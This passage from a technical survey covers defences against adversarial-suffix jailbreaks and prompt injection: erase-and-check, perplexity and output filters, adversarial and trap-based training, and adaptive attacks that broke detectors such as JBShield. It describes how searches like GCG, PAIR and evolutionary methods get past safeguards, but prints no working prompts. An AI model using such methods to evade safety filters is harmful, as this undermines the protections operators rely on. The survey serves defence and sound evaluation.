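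The certificate does not cover suffixes longer than d, rewording, or harmful requests that the filter misses even without a suffix. Pratap and colleagues found that the number of tokens erased did not affect how often their fluent jailbreaks succeeded, because deleting the end of the prompt did not turn it back into a plain harmful request.

The short suffixes of Xiu and colleagues fall within the guarantee if d is at least as large as the suffix, even though they read like ordinary text. Several of Li and Liu's suffixes have between 24 and 60 tokens, so a limit of 20 would not cover them. Raising d costs more computation, and the cost grows much faster if the attacker can put tokens elsewhere in the prompt. For a 40-token prompt and d = 20, the numbers are:

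| Position of the adversarial tokens | Versions to check |
|---|---|
| At the end | 21 |
| In one block anywhere | About 600 |
| Scattered anywhere | About 600 billion |

Kumar and colleagues also offer faster versions without a guarantee. One checks a random 30% of the shortened prompts and still detects more than 90% of GCG attacks, but it may skip the shortened prompt that restores the original request.

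Every extra check is another chance to reject a harmless prompt. For example, a question about how to kill a frozen computer program looks more harmful once its last few words are erased. Even so, erase-and-check with d = 20 wrongly rejected only 3% of safe prompts with Llama 2 and 2% with DistilBERT, which Kumar and colleagues had trained to recognise shortened safe prompts as safe. They wrote the safe prompts in DistilBERT's training data themselves, so an operator would need to repeat the measurement on real messages, including code and less common languages.

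### Combining defences

Operators can limit the damage to harmless messages by applying the more disruptive defences only where they seem necessary. Jain and colleagues suggest paraphrasing only the prompts that a perplexity filter flags, so that a false alarm leads to a slightly worse answer instead of a rejection. The filter would still miss fluent attacks, which would then reach the model without being paraphrased.

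A filter on the model's answers can catch some of those attacks. Li and Liu checked the answers to their three kinds of suffix with Llama Guard 3, a classifier that looks for harmful content. On its own, it cut the success rate from 54.4% to 6.1% for random characters, from 64.7% to 8.5% for GCG and from 76.9% to 17.5% for low-perplexity suffixes. Adding the perplexity filter lowered the rate for GCG to 1.0% or less but left the rate for low-perplexity suffixes at about 17%. Llama Guard blocked a similar share of answers for all three, between 52% and 56%, because it responded to the harmful content, not the suffix's style.

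## Training a model to withstand suffixes

Filters and defensive prompts leave the model's weights unchanged. A developer can also train the model itself to refuse when a suffix follows a harmful request. Adversarial training does this in a loop:

1. Search for suffixes that make the current model comply with a set of harmful requests.
2. Change the weights so that refusals become more likely with those suffixes attached.
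3. Train on harmless requests with helpful answers as well, so that the model does not learn to refuse everything.
4. Return to the first step, because the new weights may have new weaknesses.

### The cost of searching during training

*HarmBench* describes an early version of this training, called R2D2. A full GCG search against a 7B model took 20 minutes per request on one data-centre graphics card. R2D2 made 500 updates to the weights, each using eight attacked requests. Starting a new full search for each one would have meant 4,000 searches, or about 1,330 hours on one card.

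R2D2 instead keeps a pool of 180 attacked requests. For each update it takes eight of them, improves each suffix with five GCG steps and returns them to the pool, so the next search continues where the last one stopped. Every 50 updates it restarts a fifth of the suffixes to keep the pool varied. Training took 16 hours on eight GPUs, or 128 GPU-hours. Continuing earlier searches saves compute, but each place in the pool received only about 110 GCG steps over the whole run. GCG succeeded on 5.9% of requests to the trained model, compared with 31.8% for Llama-2-7B-Chat.

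*Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (Fu and Wang, 2026) studies a method that takes much less compute than searching for tokens. It slightly shifts the embeddings of a harmful request in the direction that makes the model most likely to comply, then trains the model to refuse the shifted request. Gradient descent finds these shifts quickly, so training a 7B or 8B model took 13 to 17 minutes. On Vicuna-7B, GCG's success rate fell from 84.6% to 12.6%.

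It is not obvious why small shifts to a request should protect against added tokens. For a simplified model, Fu and Wang prove an upper limit on the error under a suffix attack, and the limit falls as the permitted shift grows. However, the proof treats the trained embedding table as fixed, and training with a larger shift might produce a different table.

### Short training suffixes and long attacks

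Searching for longer suffixes takes more time, which makes training slower. In *Short-length Adversarial Training Helps LLMs Defend Long-length Jailbreak Attacks* (Fu, Ding and colleagues, 2025), training Vicuna-7B took 13.8 hours with 20-token suffixes and 20.4 hours with 50-token ones. The paper's main claim is that a developer can train a model to withstand suffixes with a length of order M by using suffixes with a length of order √M.

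The proof concerns a system far simpler than a chatbot. Each prompt is a list of N solved examples followed by a new problem. Each example has d input numbers and an answer, which is a weighted sum of the inputs. The weights are hidden but fixed within a prompt, so the model can infer them from the examples. The model is a linear transformer with one attention layer and none of the usual non-linear steps. In place of suffix tokens, the attacker adds M more examples to the end of the list and shifts their inputs by a limited amount to make the prediction as wrong as possible.

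Fu and colleagues could not solve this training problem exactly, so they analysed training on an upper limit of its loss. The trained model turns out to rely less on the examples. When the attack term dominates, this reliance shrinks roughly as 1/M_train², where M_train is the number of attacked examples in training. The squared error that an attack causes grows with M_test² and with the square of the reliance, which gives the last term of the bound:

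error ≤ A × d + B × d²/N + C × N² × M_test²/M_train⁴

A, B and C are constants that the theory leaves unspecified. The last term depends on √M_test/M_train, raised to the fourth power.

Suppose the soup company trains its chatbot against 10-token suffixes, and attackers use 30 tokens. Then M_test²/M_train⁴ is 900/10,000, or 0.09. If the attackers move to 120 tokens, the ratio rises to 1.44. Doubling the training length to 20 tokens brings it back to 14,400/160,000, or 0.09. So if the attackers' suffixes become four times as long, the training suffixes must be twice as long to keep the ratio the same.

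Fu and colleagues then trained five open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on GCG suffixes of 5 to 50 tokens. Each training search tested 9,600 swaps, compared with 256,000 in a standard GCG run. Each batch contained eight attacked requests and 56 harmless ones. They attacked the trained models with suffixes of up to 120 tokens, and later repeated part of the experiment on Vicuna-13B. These are GCG's success rates on that model:

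| Length of test suffix | No training | Trained on 5 tokens | Trained on 20 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 92% | 11% | 12% |
| 20 | 99% | 30% | 11% |
| 80 | 96% | 67% | 6% |
| 120 | 98% | 68% | 7% |

Going from 5 to 80 test tokens is a 16-fold increase, so the rule requires a fourfold increase in training length, from 5 to 20. The success rate was 11% with 5 training tokens and 5 test tokens, and 6% with 20 training tokens and 80 test tokens. A proportional rule fits less well because it predicts the same success rate for 20 test tokens after training on 5 as for 80 after training on 20. The actual rates were 30% and 6%. This comparison uses only two training lengths and one model.

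On the five smaller models, the correlation between √M_test/M_train and GCG's success rate was above 0.7. This is weaker support for the square root than it seems, because almost any measure that rises with test length and falls with training length would correlate with success. The relation also failed for some attacks not used in training. On Llama-3-8B, the correlation was 0.26 for BEAST, which builds a suffix by beam search, and zero for GCQ, another suffix search.

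A developer can use the theorem to see how the training length should grow with the attack length M, but not to choose a specific length, because "of order √M" means c × √M for some fixed but unknown c. For a 100-token attack, the required training length would be 10 tokens if c is 1, but 150 if c is 15, which is longer than the attack itself.

The bound also does not guarantee a useful model, because in the detailed version of the theorem, the part that training cannot reduce is four times the average error of a model that always predicts zero. It limits a regression error, which nobody can convert into a jailbreak rate.

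In these experiments, GCG ran for 500 steps regardless of the test suffix's length, so the longest suffixes got the fewest steps per token. A longer search might find more effective long suffixes.

### Setting traps for the search

*Snare*, first released in February 2026 as TrapSuffix, describes training that misdirects the search for a suffix. The researchers choose 100 trap strings that are rare in ordinary text, then train a small set of added weights. This makes trap tokens look like good swaps in both loss and gradient, so the search drifts towards them. The model also learns to give a harmless answer that is not a refusal when a trap string is present, so an attack that stops as soon as the refusal phrases disappear will stop too early. A suffix that does work will often contain a trap string, which the operator can detect.

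The researchers tested five attacks on Qwen-2.5-7B, Llama-3-8B and Vicuna-13B, with 100 requests each. The last two columns give the jailbreaks that still occurred with the defence on all three models, and how many of those the trap strings revealed.

| Attack | Llama-3-8B, no defence | Llama-3-8B, with traps | Jailbreaks, all models | Traced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 7% | 0% | 9 | 4 |
| Probe, a faster GCG variant | 6% | 1% | 5 | 1 |
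| AutoDAN | 29% | 0% | 4 | 3 |
| JSAA, a random search | 85% | 0% | 15 | 10 |
| Transfer, a search designed for transfer | 38% | 0% | 91 | 91 |

Averaged over all models and attacks, the reported success rate fell from 53% to 1%. The twelve comparison defences (eight methods, four of them in two versions) included a perplexity filter, which left the rate at 36%, SmoothLLM (23%) and Llama Guard (25% or 26%). Two guard models, WildGuard and GuardReasoner, did as well as the traps, with rates of 0% to 1%, but they added at least two seconds per request and more than 15 gigabytes of memory. The traps added 16 megabytes and almost no delay.

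The 1% figure excludes every jailbreak that the operator could trace. In total, 124 of 1,500 attempts, about 8%, produced harmful answers. For the Transfer attack, the reported rate is zero on every model, but the models gave harmful answers in about 30% of attempts. Tracing prevents harm only if the operator also blocks the flagged requests. A single trap token is enough to flag a request, and on Vicuna this rule would flag at least a tenth of the ordinary texts the researchers checked.

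The training requests came from the same set of 100 JailbreakBench requests used in the test, so the results may not hold for new requests.

### Removing a weakness or obstructing the search

Training can defeat a search by leaving few working suffixes or by making them hard to find. The toy chatbot with six tokens has 216 possible three-token suffixes. Suppose 12 of them make it reveal the soup recipe. One defence removes most of the weakness by retraining the chatbot so that only one of the 12 still works. Another leaves all 12 working and obstructs only GCG's search, by changing the gradient so that it favours useless tokens. GCG might fail in both cases, but trying all 216 suffixes would find one working suffix in the first and 12 in the second.

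The trap method is designed to obstruct attacks, most clearly by making their searches stop early. AutoDAN, which treats any response without refusal phrases as a success, almost always stopped at a harmless answer. An attacker who checked whether the answers were harmful would keep searching.

The researchers' adaptive tests do not settle whether the training also removes anything. The tests used only GCG, and only on Qwen. In one test, the attacker knew between 20% and 100% of the trap strings and avoided them. GCG failed on all 25 requests at every level of knowledge, but that is consistent with a true success rate of up to about 11%. In the other, the attacker knew all the traps and ran for 1,000, 2,000 or 4,000 steps. GCG again never succeeded, though its average loss fell from 1.19 to 1.07 and then to 0.95. Each doubling of the steps lowered the loss by the same amount, so the search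 was still making progress, but more slowly.

GCG was also a weak choice for these tests. Without a defence, it succeeded on 28% of requests to Qwen, compared with 94% for JSAA and 89% for Transfer. With the traps, JSAA still produced untraced jailbreaks on 5% of requests. Running JSAA and Transfer with all trap strings banned would have been more informative.

The earlier finding that suffixes from the original models fail on the trained copies is some evidence of a real change in the model, since a misled search cannot explain it. But gibberish suffixes are fragile, so other changes to the weights might break them too. Removing any two of the four trap terms from training still left GCG with no successes on 25 requests. It is therefore unclear whether the traps themselves stop GCG, and a copy trained on ordinary refusals would have been a useful control.

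R2D2, an adversarial training method, trains the model to refuse and also lowers the probability of the exact target text that GCG aims for. GCG could no longer reach a low loss on the trained model, but it might do better if it aimed for a different opening.

Disabling a model's refusal mechanism directly provides evidence that does not depend on a search. *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (Coalson and Hong, 2026) trains a model in ten rounds. Each round finds a direction that controls refusal, removes it along with all the earlier ones, and trains the model to refuse without them. On Llama-3-8B, removing all ten directions after training raised the rate of harmful answers only from 0% to 1%. The rate reached 97% in a version trained with only the newest direction removed in each round. The first model therefore has another way to refuse when those directions are removed.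 However, the last five directions hardly responded to any prompt, so some of its refusals depend on a mechanism that nobody has identified.

### Readable jailbreaks and harmless requests

Training on suffixes also gives some protection against jailbreaks written in ordinary language, but less reliably than against suffix attacks. R2D2 helped less against PAIR and TAP than against GCG. In Fu and colleagues' experiments, training on 20-token suffixes cut PAIR's success rate from 84% to 42% on Vicuna-7B and from 71% to 25% on Qwen2.5-7B. Longer training suffixes brought no further gain. The success rate of DeepInception, a fixed role-play prompt, fell to 0% on both models.

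Coalson and Hong compared their method with four other kinds of safety training by running GCG and PAIR directly against each trained model. The table gives their results for Llama-3-8B. The harmless requests come from XSTest, a set of safe questions that resemble dangerous ones, and the last column is the MT-Bench conversation score.

| Training | GCG | PAIR | Harmless requests answered | MT-Bench |
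|---|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 17.5% | 18.5% | 98% | 6.4 |
| Refusing after a harmful opening | 8.5% | 4.5% | 26% | 3.8 |
| Shifted embeddings | 1.0% | 15.5% | 18% | 5.3 |
| Shifted internal representations | 4.5% | 5.5% | 60% | 6.1 |
| One refusal direction removed | 2.5% | 5.5% | 70% | 5.5 |
| Ten refusal directions removed | 1.0% | 1.5% | 92% | 6.1 |

Training on shifted embeddings stopped nearly all GCG attacks but hardly reduced PAIR's success rate, and the trained model refused most of the harmless questions. If GCG had been the only attack tested, this training would have tied for first. Fu and Wang found that the same kind of training protected better against PAIR, for example cutting its success rate from 41.8% to 5.0% on Llama-3.1-8B, so the result depends on the model and the set-up.

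The ten-direction method looks best here, but Coalson and Hong included 200 other XSTest questions in its training, which gives it an advantage in the third column. On Gemma-2-9B, an attack that reverses the order of the words still succeeded 21.5% of the time against this method, compared with 0% after training on shifted internal representations.

Training a model to withstand suffixes can make it much less useful. In Fu and Wang's tests, a judge preferred the original Mistral-7B's answers to those of an older reference model 91% of the time. After training on shifted embeddings, this fell to 16%. Their improved version, which also evens out the strength of the directions in the embedding table, reached only 29%. On Llama-3.1-8B, the improved version did worse than the ordinary one, at 30% compared with 46%.

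The trap method appears to harm the model's general abilities less, changing MMLU scores by at most about four points. But multiple-choice tests cannot measure over-refusal, and one of the scores is suspect. Before this training, Vicuna got 8.8% on a science test where guessing should give about 25%.

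## Testing a defence against an attacker who knows it

An attacker who knows that a chatbot has a filter, a protective prompt or extra safety training will look for inputs that work despite it. Many published tests leave this attacker out and instead reuse suffixes found on an undefended model, or run GCG with its default settings. In an adaptive attack, the attacker searches for inputs with the defence in place and changes the search objective or method to get past it.

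### What stored suffixes and default settings miss

A stored suffix is one of an enormous number of possible strings, and the search selected it for a different system. If it fails on a defended model, other suffixes may still work.

Fixed attacks can also fail when there is no defence. Nasr and colleagues tested AI agents by planting instructions in text the agents read. On GPT-5 Mini with no added defence, the benchmark's fixed attack never succeeded, but an automated search succeeded in 75% of cases. A developer could have added a useless defence to this model, rerun the fixed attack and reported a success rate of 0%.

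Running GCG on the defended model is a better test, but its usual objective rewards only a compliant opening in the model's response. If the attack must also evade a detector, this objective doesn't guide the search towards prompts that the detector would miss.

Mistakes in a test's set-up can also hide a defence's weaknesses. In *Auditing Prompt Injection Defenses Before They Reach Users*, Yang, Stevanoski and colleagues (2025) retested StruQ and SecAlign, which train models to ignore planted instructions. The original test code optimised suffixes with one chat template and tested them with another. In the new tests on Mistral-7B, GCG succeeded 88% of the time against StruQ, up from the reported 15%, and 18% of the time against SecAlign, up from 1%. The template error probably explains much of the gap, although Yang and colleagues also retrained the defended models themselves.

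AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks on image classifiers, makes such failures less common in that field. *All you need to break LLMs are Black-Box, Adapting, Efficient, Transferable, Harmful* (2026) notes that no equivalent exists for jailbreaks. Each team must therefore design its own attack, and a poorly designed one makes the defence look stronger than it is.

### Twelve defences and four kinds of attack

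Nasr and colleagues attacked twelve defences using gradient search, reinforcement learning, evolutionary search and human attackers. In the evolutionary search, a language model rewrote the most promising attacks after seeing how the defended system responded. The human attackers were more than 500 people in a competition with $20,000 in prizes. The researchers chose the methods that seemed most suitable for each defence, so they did not try all four on every one. They broke most of the defences more than 90% of the time, although most were originally reported to have attack success rates near zero.

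Only two of the twelve, RPO and Circuit Breakers, are meant to stop jailbreaks. Circuit Breakers trains a model to disrupt the internal representations that lead to harmful answers. The reinforcement-learning attack succeeded on 98% of requests against RPO and 100% against Circuit Breakers. *Revisiting JBShield* (Derya and Sunar, 2026) cites another attack that reached 100% on both released Circuit Breakers models, but it changed the embeddings directly, which a chat user cannot do.

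The other ten defences deal with prompt injection. The table shows results for seven of them on Gemini 2.5 Pro, where the search could make up to 800 queries per case. The median excludes failed searches.

| Defence | Fixed attack | Evolutionary search | Median queries to first success | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 13 | 74% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 14 | 75% |
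| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 14 | 73% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 21 | 72% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 22 | 59% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 30 | 39% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 20 | 58% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 46 | 39% |

MELON and PIGuard completely stopped the fixed attack, but the search still found attacks that worked against both. PIGuard, a classifier that looks for planted instructions, was the most effective defence against the search, but it also cut the number of ordinary tasks the agent completed by about half.

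The defence MELON runs the agent a second time with a different request and checks whether it takes the same actions. On Llama-3.3-70B, the attacker's search succeeded 76% of the time with no knowledge of MELON and 95% with full knowledge of it.

Some defences made attacks harder. Spotlighting, which marks the boundaries of trusted text, cut the search's success rate on GPT-5 Mini from 75% to 47%. Nasr and colleagues expect that a larger search budget would raise the rate again, but they did not test this.

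### What a suffix-only test can miss

GCG succeeded on 96% of requests against RPO, the only defence on which Nasr and colleagues used a gradient attack. They still consider gradient attacks unreliable and generally recommend attacks that work directly with text.

Human attackers as a group did better than the evolutionary search. At least one person succeeded in each of the 29 scenarios where the researchers tried both, while the search succeeded in 69% of them. The comparison favours the humans, because hundreds of people could attempt a scenario but the search ran only once. Of the three people who attempted all 29 scenarios, one succeeded in 75% and the other two did worse than the search.

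A test that uses only suffixes can therefore miss weaknesses that readable prompts would reveal, and can even rank two models in the wrong order. In *Risk Under Pressure*, Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026) used 200 HarmBench requests to test Qwen3-4B and a version of it with extra safety training. They compared GCG's suffixes with PAIR's readable prompts and with handwritten templates.

| Model | GCG | PAIR | Templates |
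|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 36% | 98% | 86% |
| Qwen3-4B with safety training | 67% | 75% | 83% |

The model appeared easier to break after safety training when tested with GCG, but harder to break, though still easy, when tested with PAIR. The table shows that a short suffix test can be misleading, but not which attack is stronger, because GCG ran for only ten steps instead of the usual 500.

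### Using saved stages of training

Developers can test their own models using checkpoints, which are copies of a model's weights saved during training. Outsiders usually cannot do this. Yang and colleagues used checkpoints in an audit method called Checkpoint-GCG. It first searches for a working suffix on the undefended model, where one is easy to find. It then uses that suffix as the starting point for a search on the next checkpoint, and repeats this until it reaches the finished model. Neighbouring checkpoints differ only slightly, so a suffix that works on one usually needs few changes to work on the next.

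The audit used a harmless target. The researchers planted an instruction to print one word in the text for each of 50 ordinary tasks, then searched for a suffix that would make the model obey it. These are the success rates against SecAlign:

| Model | GCG, 500 steps | GCG, as many steps as Checkpoint-GCG | Checkpoint-GCG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 6% | 12% | 88% |
| Mistral-7B | 18% | 22% | 96% |
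| Qwen2-1.5B | 32% | 32% | 84% |

Extra steps alone barely helped GCG, so most of the gain came from the better starting points. Working suffixes existed for most of the tasks, so ordinary GCG's failures were due to its weak search.

An outside attacker would not normally have the checkpoints, but could still exploit the weakness. Yang and colleagues optimised one suffix on ten tasks with the defended Llama-3-8B, and it worked on 75.3% of 198 other tasks. The same suffix, without further search, also worked 63.9% of the time on Meta-SecAlign-8B, a related model that Meta released separately. Suffixes from ordinary GCG never worked on that model, and neither did Checkpoint-GCG suffixes from the Mistral and Qwen models. The AI-designed attacks in *Claudini* broke the larger Meta-SecAlign-70B without using any checkpoints.

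The audit can also supply training data. Further training the model on suffixes from Checkpoint-GCG reduced the attack's success rate on 20 held-out tasks from 100% to 50%, while training on ordinary GCG suffixes reduced it only to 85%. Every task used the same planted instruction, so the improvement may not carry over to other instructions.

The evidence for jailbreaks is much more limited. In a pilot with five-token suffixes on a safety-trained Llama-3-8B, checkpoints raised the success rate from 56% to 68%, as judged by a rule that checks for refusal phrases.

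### A detector that reported 0%

JBShield is a jailbreak detector that reads two signals inside the model, one for harmful content and one for jailbreaking. It flags a prompt only if both are strong. Its developers reported a 0% attack success rate on Llama-3-8B, even for a version of GCG they adapted to attack JBShield. According to Derya and Sunar, the developers did not describe the adapted objective in detail or release code for it, so others could not easily check how strong the attack was.

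Derya and Sunar had full access to the detector and designed three kinds of attack objective. The table shows the best result for each on 100 HarmBench requests. An attack counted as successful if the model's answer was harmful and the detector missed the prompt.

| Objective | Suffixes produced | Success rate among those suffixes | Requests broken out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weaken refusal | 98 | 6.1% | 6 |
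| Evade the detector | 94 | 50.0% | 47 |
| Both | 88 | 53.4% | 47 |

The combined objective has the highest reported success rate, but only because the percentages leave out requests for which the search produced no suffix. Out of all 100 requests, it did no better than the objective that targets only the detector. Either one shows that JBShield's 0% does not hold against a tailored attack. JBShield also has a component that steers the model back towards refusal, but the combined attack still succeeded on 27 requests with this component switched on.

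Derya and Sunar then built a replacement detector that checks several layers of the model. Their best adaptive attack on it succeeded 7% of the time and took 13 times as many steps as the attack on JBShield. That is a much better result than JBShield's, but most searches ran to the 600-step limit, so a longer search might succeed more often. The new detector caught 58% of PAIR's readable prompts, while JBShield caught 77%. All these experiments used one model, and nobody outside the team has yet attacked the replacement.

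Deployed systems can have similar weaknesses. In 2026, the UK AI Security Institute's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* reported that optimised, meaningless prefixes had evaded the input classifiers of two leading laboratories. The institute had informed both laboratories before publication.

### Whether a defence breaks and what it costs to break

Nasr and colleagues assume an attacker who knows the defence and has plenty of computing power. Many real attackers have neither, so a defence that fails this test could still stop most attackers. Nasr and colleagues reply that they are asking whether a defence works, not how hard it is to break. They accept that a defence can rely on an attack needing too much computation, but only if it needs far more than a cluster of graphics cards can do in a day.

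Ehghaghi and colleagues argue that real attackers have limited resources, so a defender can succeed by making attacks take more resources than they are worth. They plot each attack's success rate against the computation used, which shows how quickly the attack gets results.

Whether a defence can be broken at all matters most when one success could cause serious harm, or when attackers can share what they find. If a universal suffix for the soup company's chatbot costs $300 to find and 1,000 people use it, the cost is 30 cents each. Open models raise the same concern, because the developer cannot withdraw copies that people have already downloaded. The cost of breaking a defence matters more when every request needs a new search, when the operator can block an account before the search finishes, or when a buyer has to choose between systems that can all be broken.

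Some defences that looked strong can be broken with little compute. Checkpoint-GCG took about 3,000 steps per task on the defended Llama-3-8B, or roughly two and a half hours on one data-centre graphics card.

A pass-or-fail result can also hide progress. Davies (2025), in *State of Jailbreaks*, reports that the UK AI Security Institute could break every leading model it tested, but that the time needed to break some of them had risen from ten minutes to seven hours within six months.

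The estimated cost of finding a jailbreak depends on the attack. *AI Security Leaderboard* estimates that in July 2026, using the random search described earlier to find a jailbreak that worked across a whole area of misuse cost about $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. On Grok, 385 of 500 combinations of techniques chosen with expert guidance succeeded, compared with 63 of 1,000 random ones. The tests excluded searches that adapt to the model, such as GCG. Neither random nor expert-guided combinations produced a jailbreak that broad for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, so the leaderboard can give only a minimum cost of random search for those models.

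Attackers can also choose the method that needs the least computation. Ehghaghi and colleagues compared the 0.5-billion and 7-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5. Succeeding on half the requests took 20 times as much computation on the larger model with GCG, but less than three times as much with templates. A developer who reported only the GCG figure would greatly overstate the protection the larger model provides.

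### What a report must state

A reader can judge a claimed success rate only if the report describes the attack in enough detail. Suffix length and search budget can change the result substantially, yet papers usually treat them as settings to tune (*Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, 2026). Outsiders generally cannot calculate the computation used for closed models (*Fair ASR*, 2026), so a report should at least give the number of calls to the model.

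The reported success rate also depends on how it is defined. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (Luo and Han, 2026) distinguishes the average over all attempts, the share of requests broken by at least one attempt, and the share broken by at least one version of the attack. If an attack works on each of ten requests in exactly one of five attempts, the average is 20%, but the share of requests broken by at least one attempt is 100%.

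Suppose a vendor offers the soup company a filter with "0% ASR against adversarial suffixes". The company asks how the vendor tested it.

| Item | What the vendor did | What the company still needs |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Gave the attacker no knowledge of the filter | Results with full knowledge of the filter |
| Position | Put the suffix after the request | Results with tokens before the request |
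| Length | Used 20 tokens | Results for shorter and longer suffixes |
| Objective | Aimed only for "Sure, here is" | An objective that includes passing the filter |
| Compute | Ran 500 GCG steps on an undefended model and none on the filtered chatbot | A new search on the filtered chatbot, with its final loss |
| Attempts | Tried one suffix and one answer per request | Success rates after 1, 25 and 100 attempts |
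| Controls | Used none | Results without the filter, with no suffix and with random suffixes |
| Judge | Searched for refusal phrases | A check of the answers by people |
| Held-out requests | Tested on the 50 requests used to tune the filter | Results on new requests |
| Harmless-use cost | Did not measure it | The share of ordinary questions that the filter blocks |

Even if the vendor's test had been otherwise sound, zero successes in 50 requests would be consistent with a true success rate of up to about 6%.

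Suppose the company repeats the test on 100 new requests and has people read the answers. Without the filter, the stored suffixes work on four requests and random suffixes on three. The filter reduces both to zero, but a new 500-step search designed to pass it succeeds on 62 requests. The filter also blocks 5% of ordinary cooking questions. The vendor's 0% is correct for the stored suffixes, but they rarely worked even without the filter.
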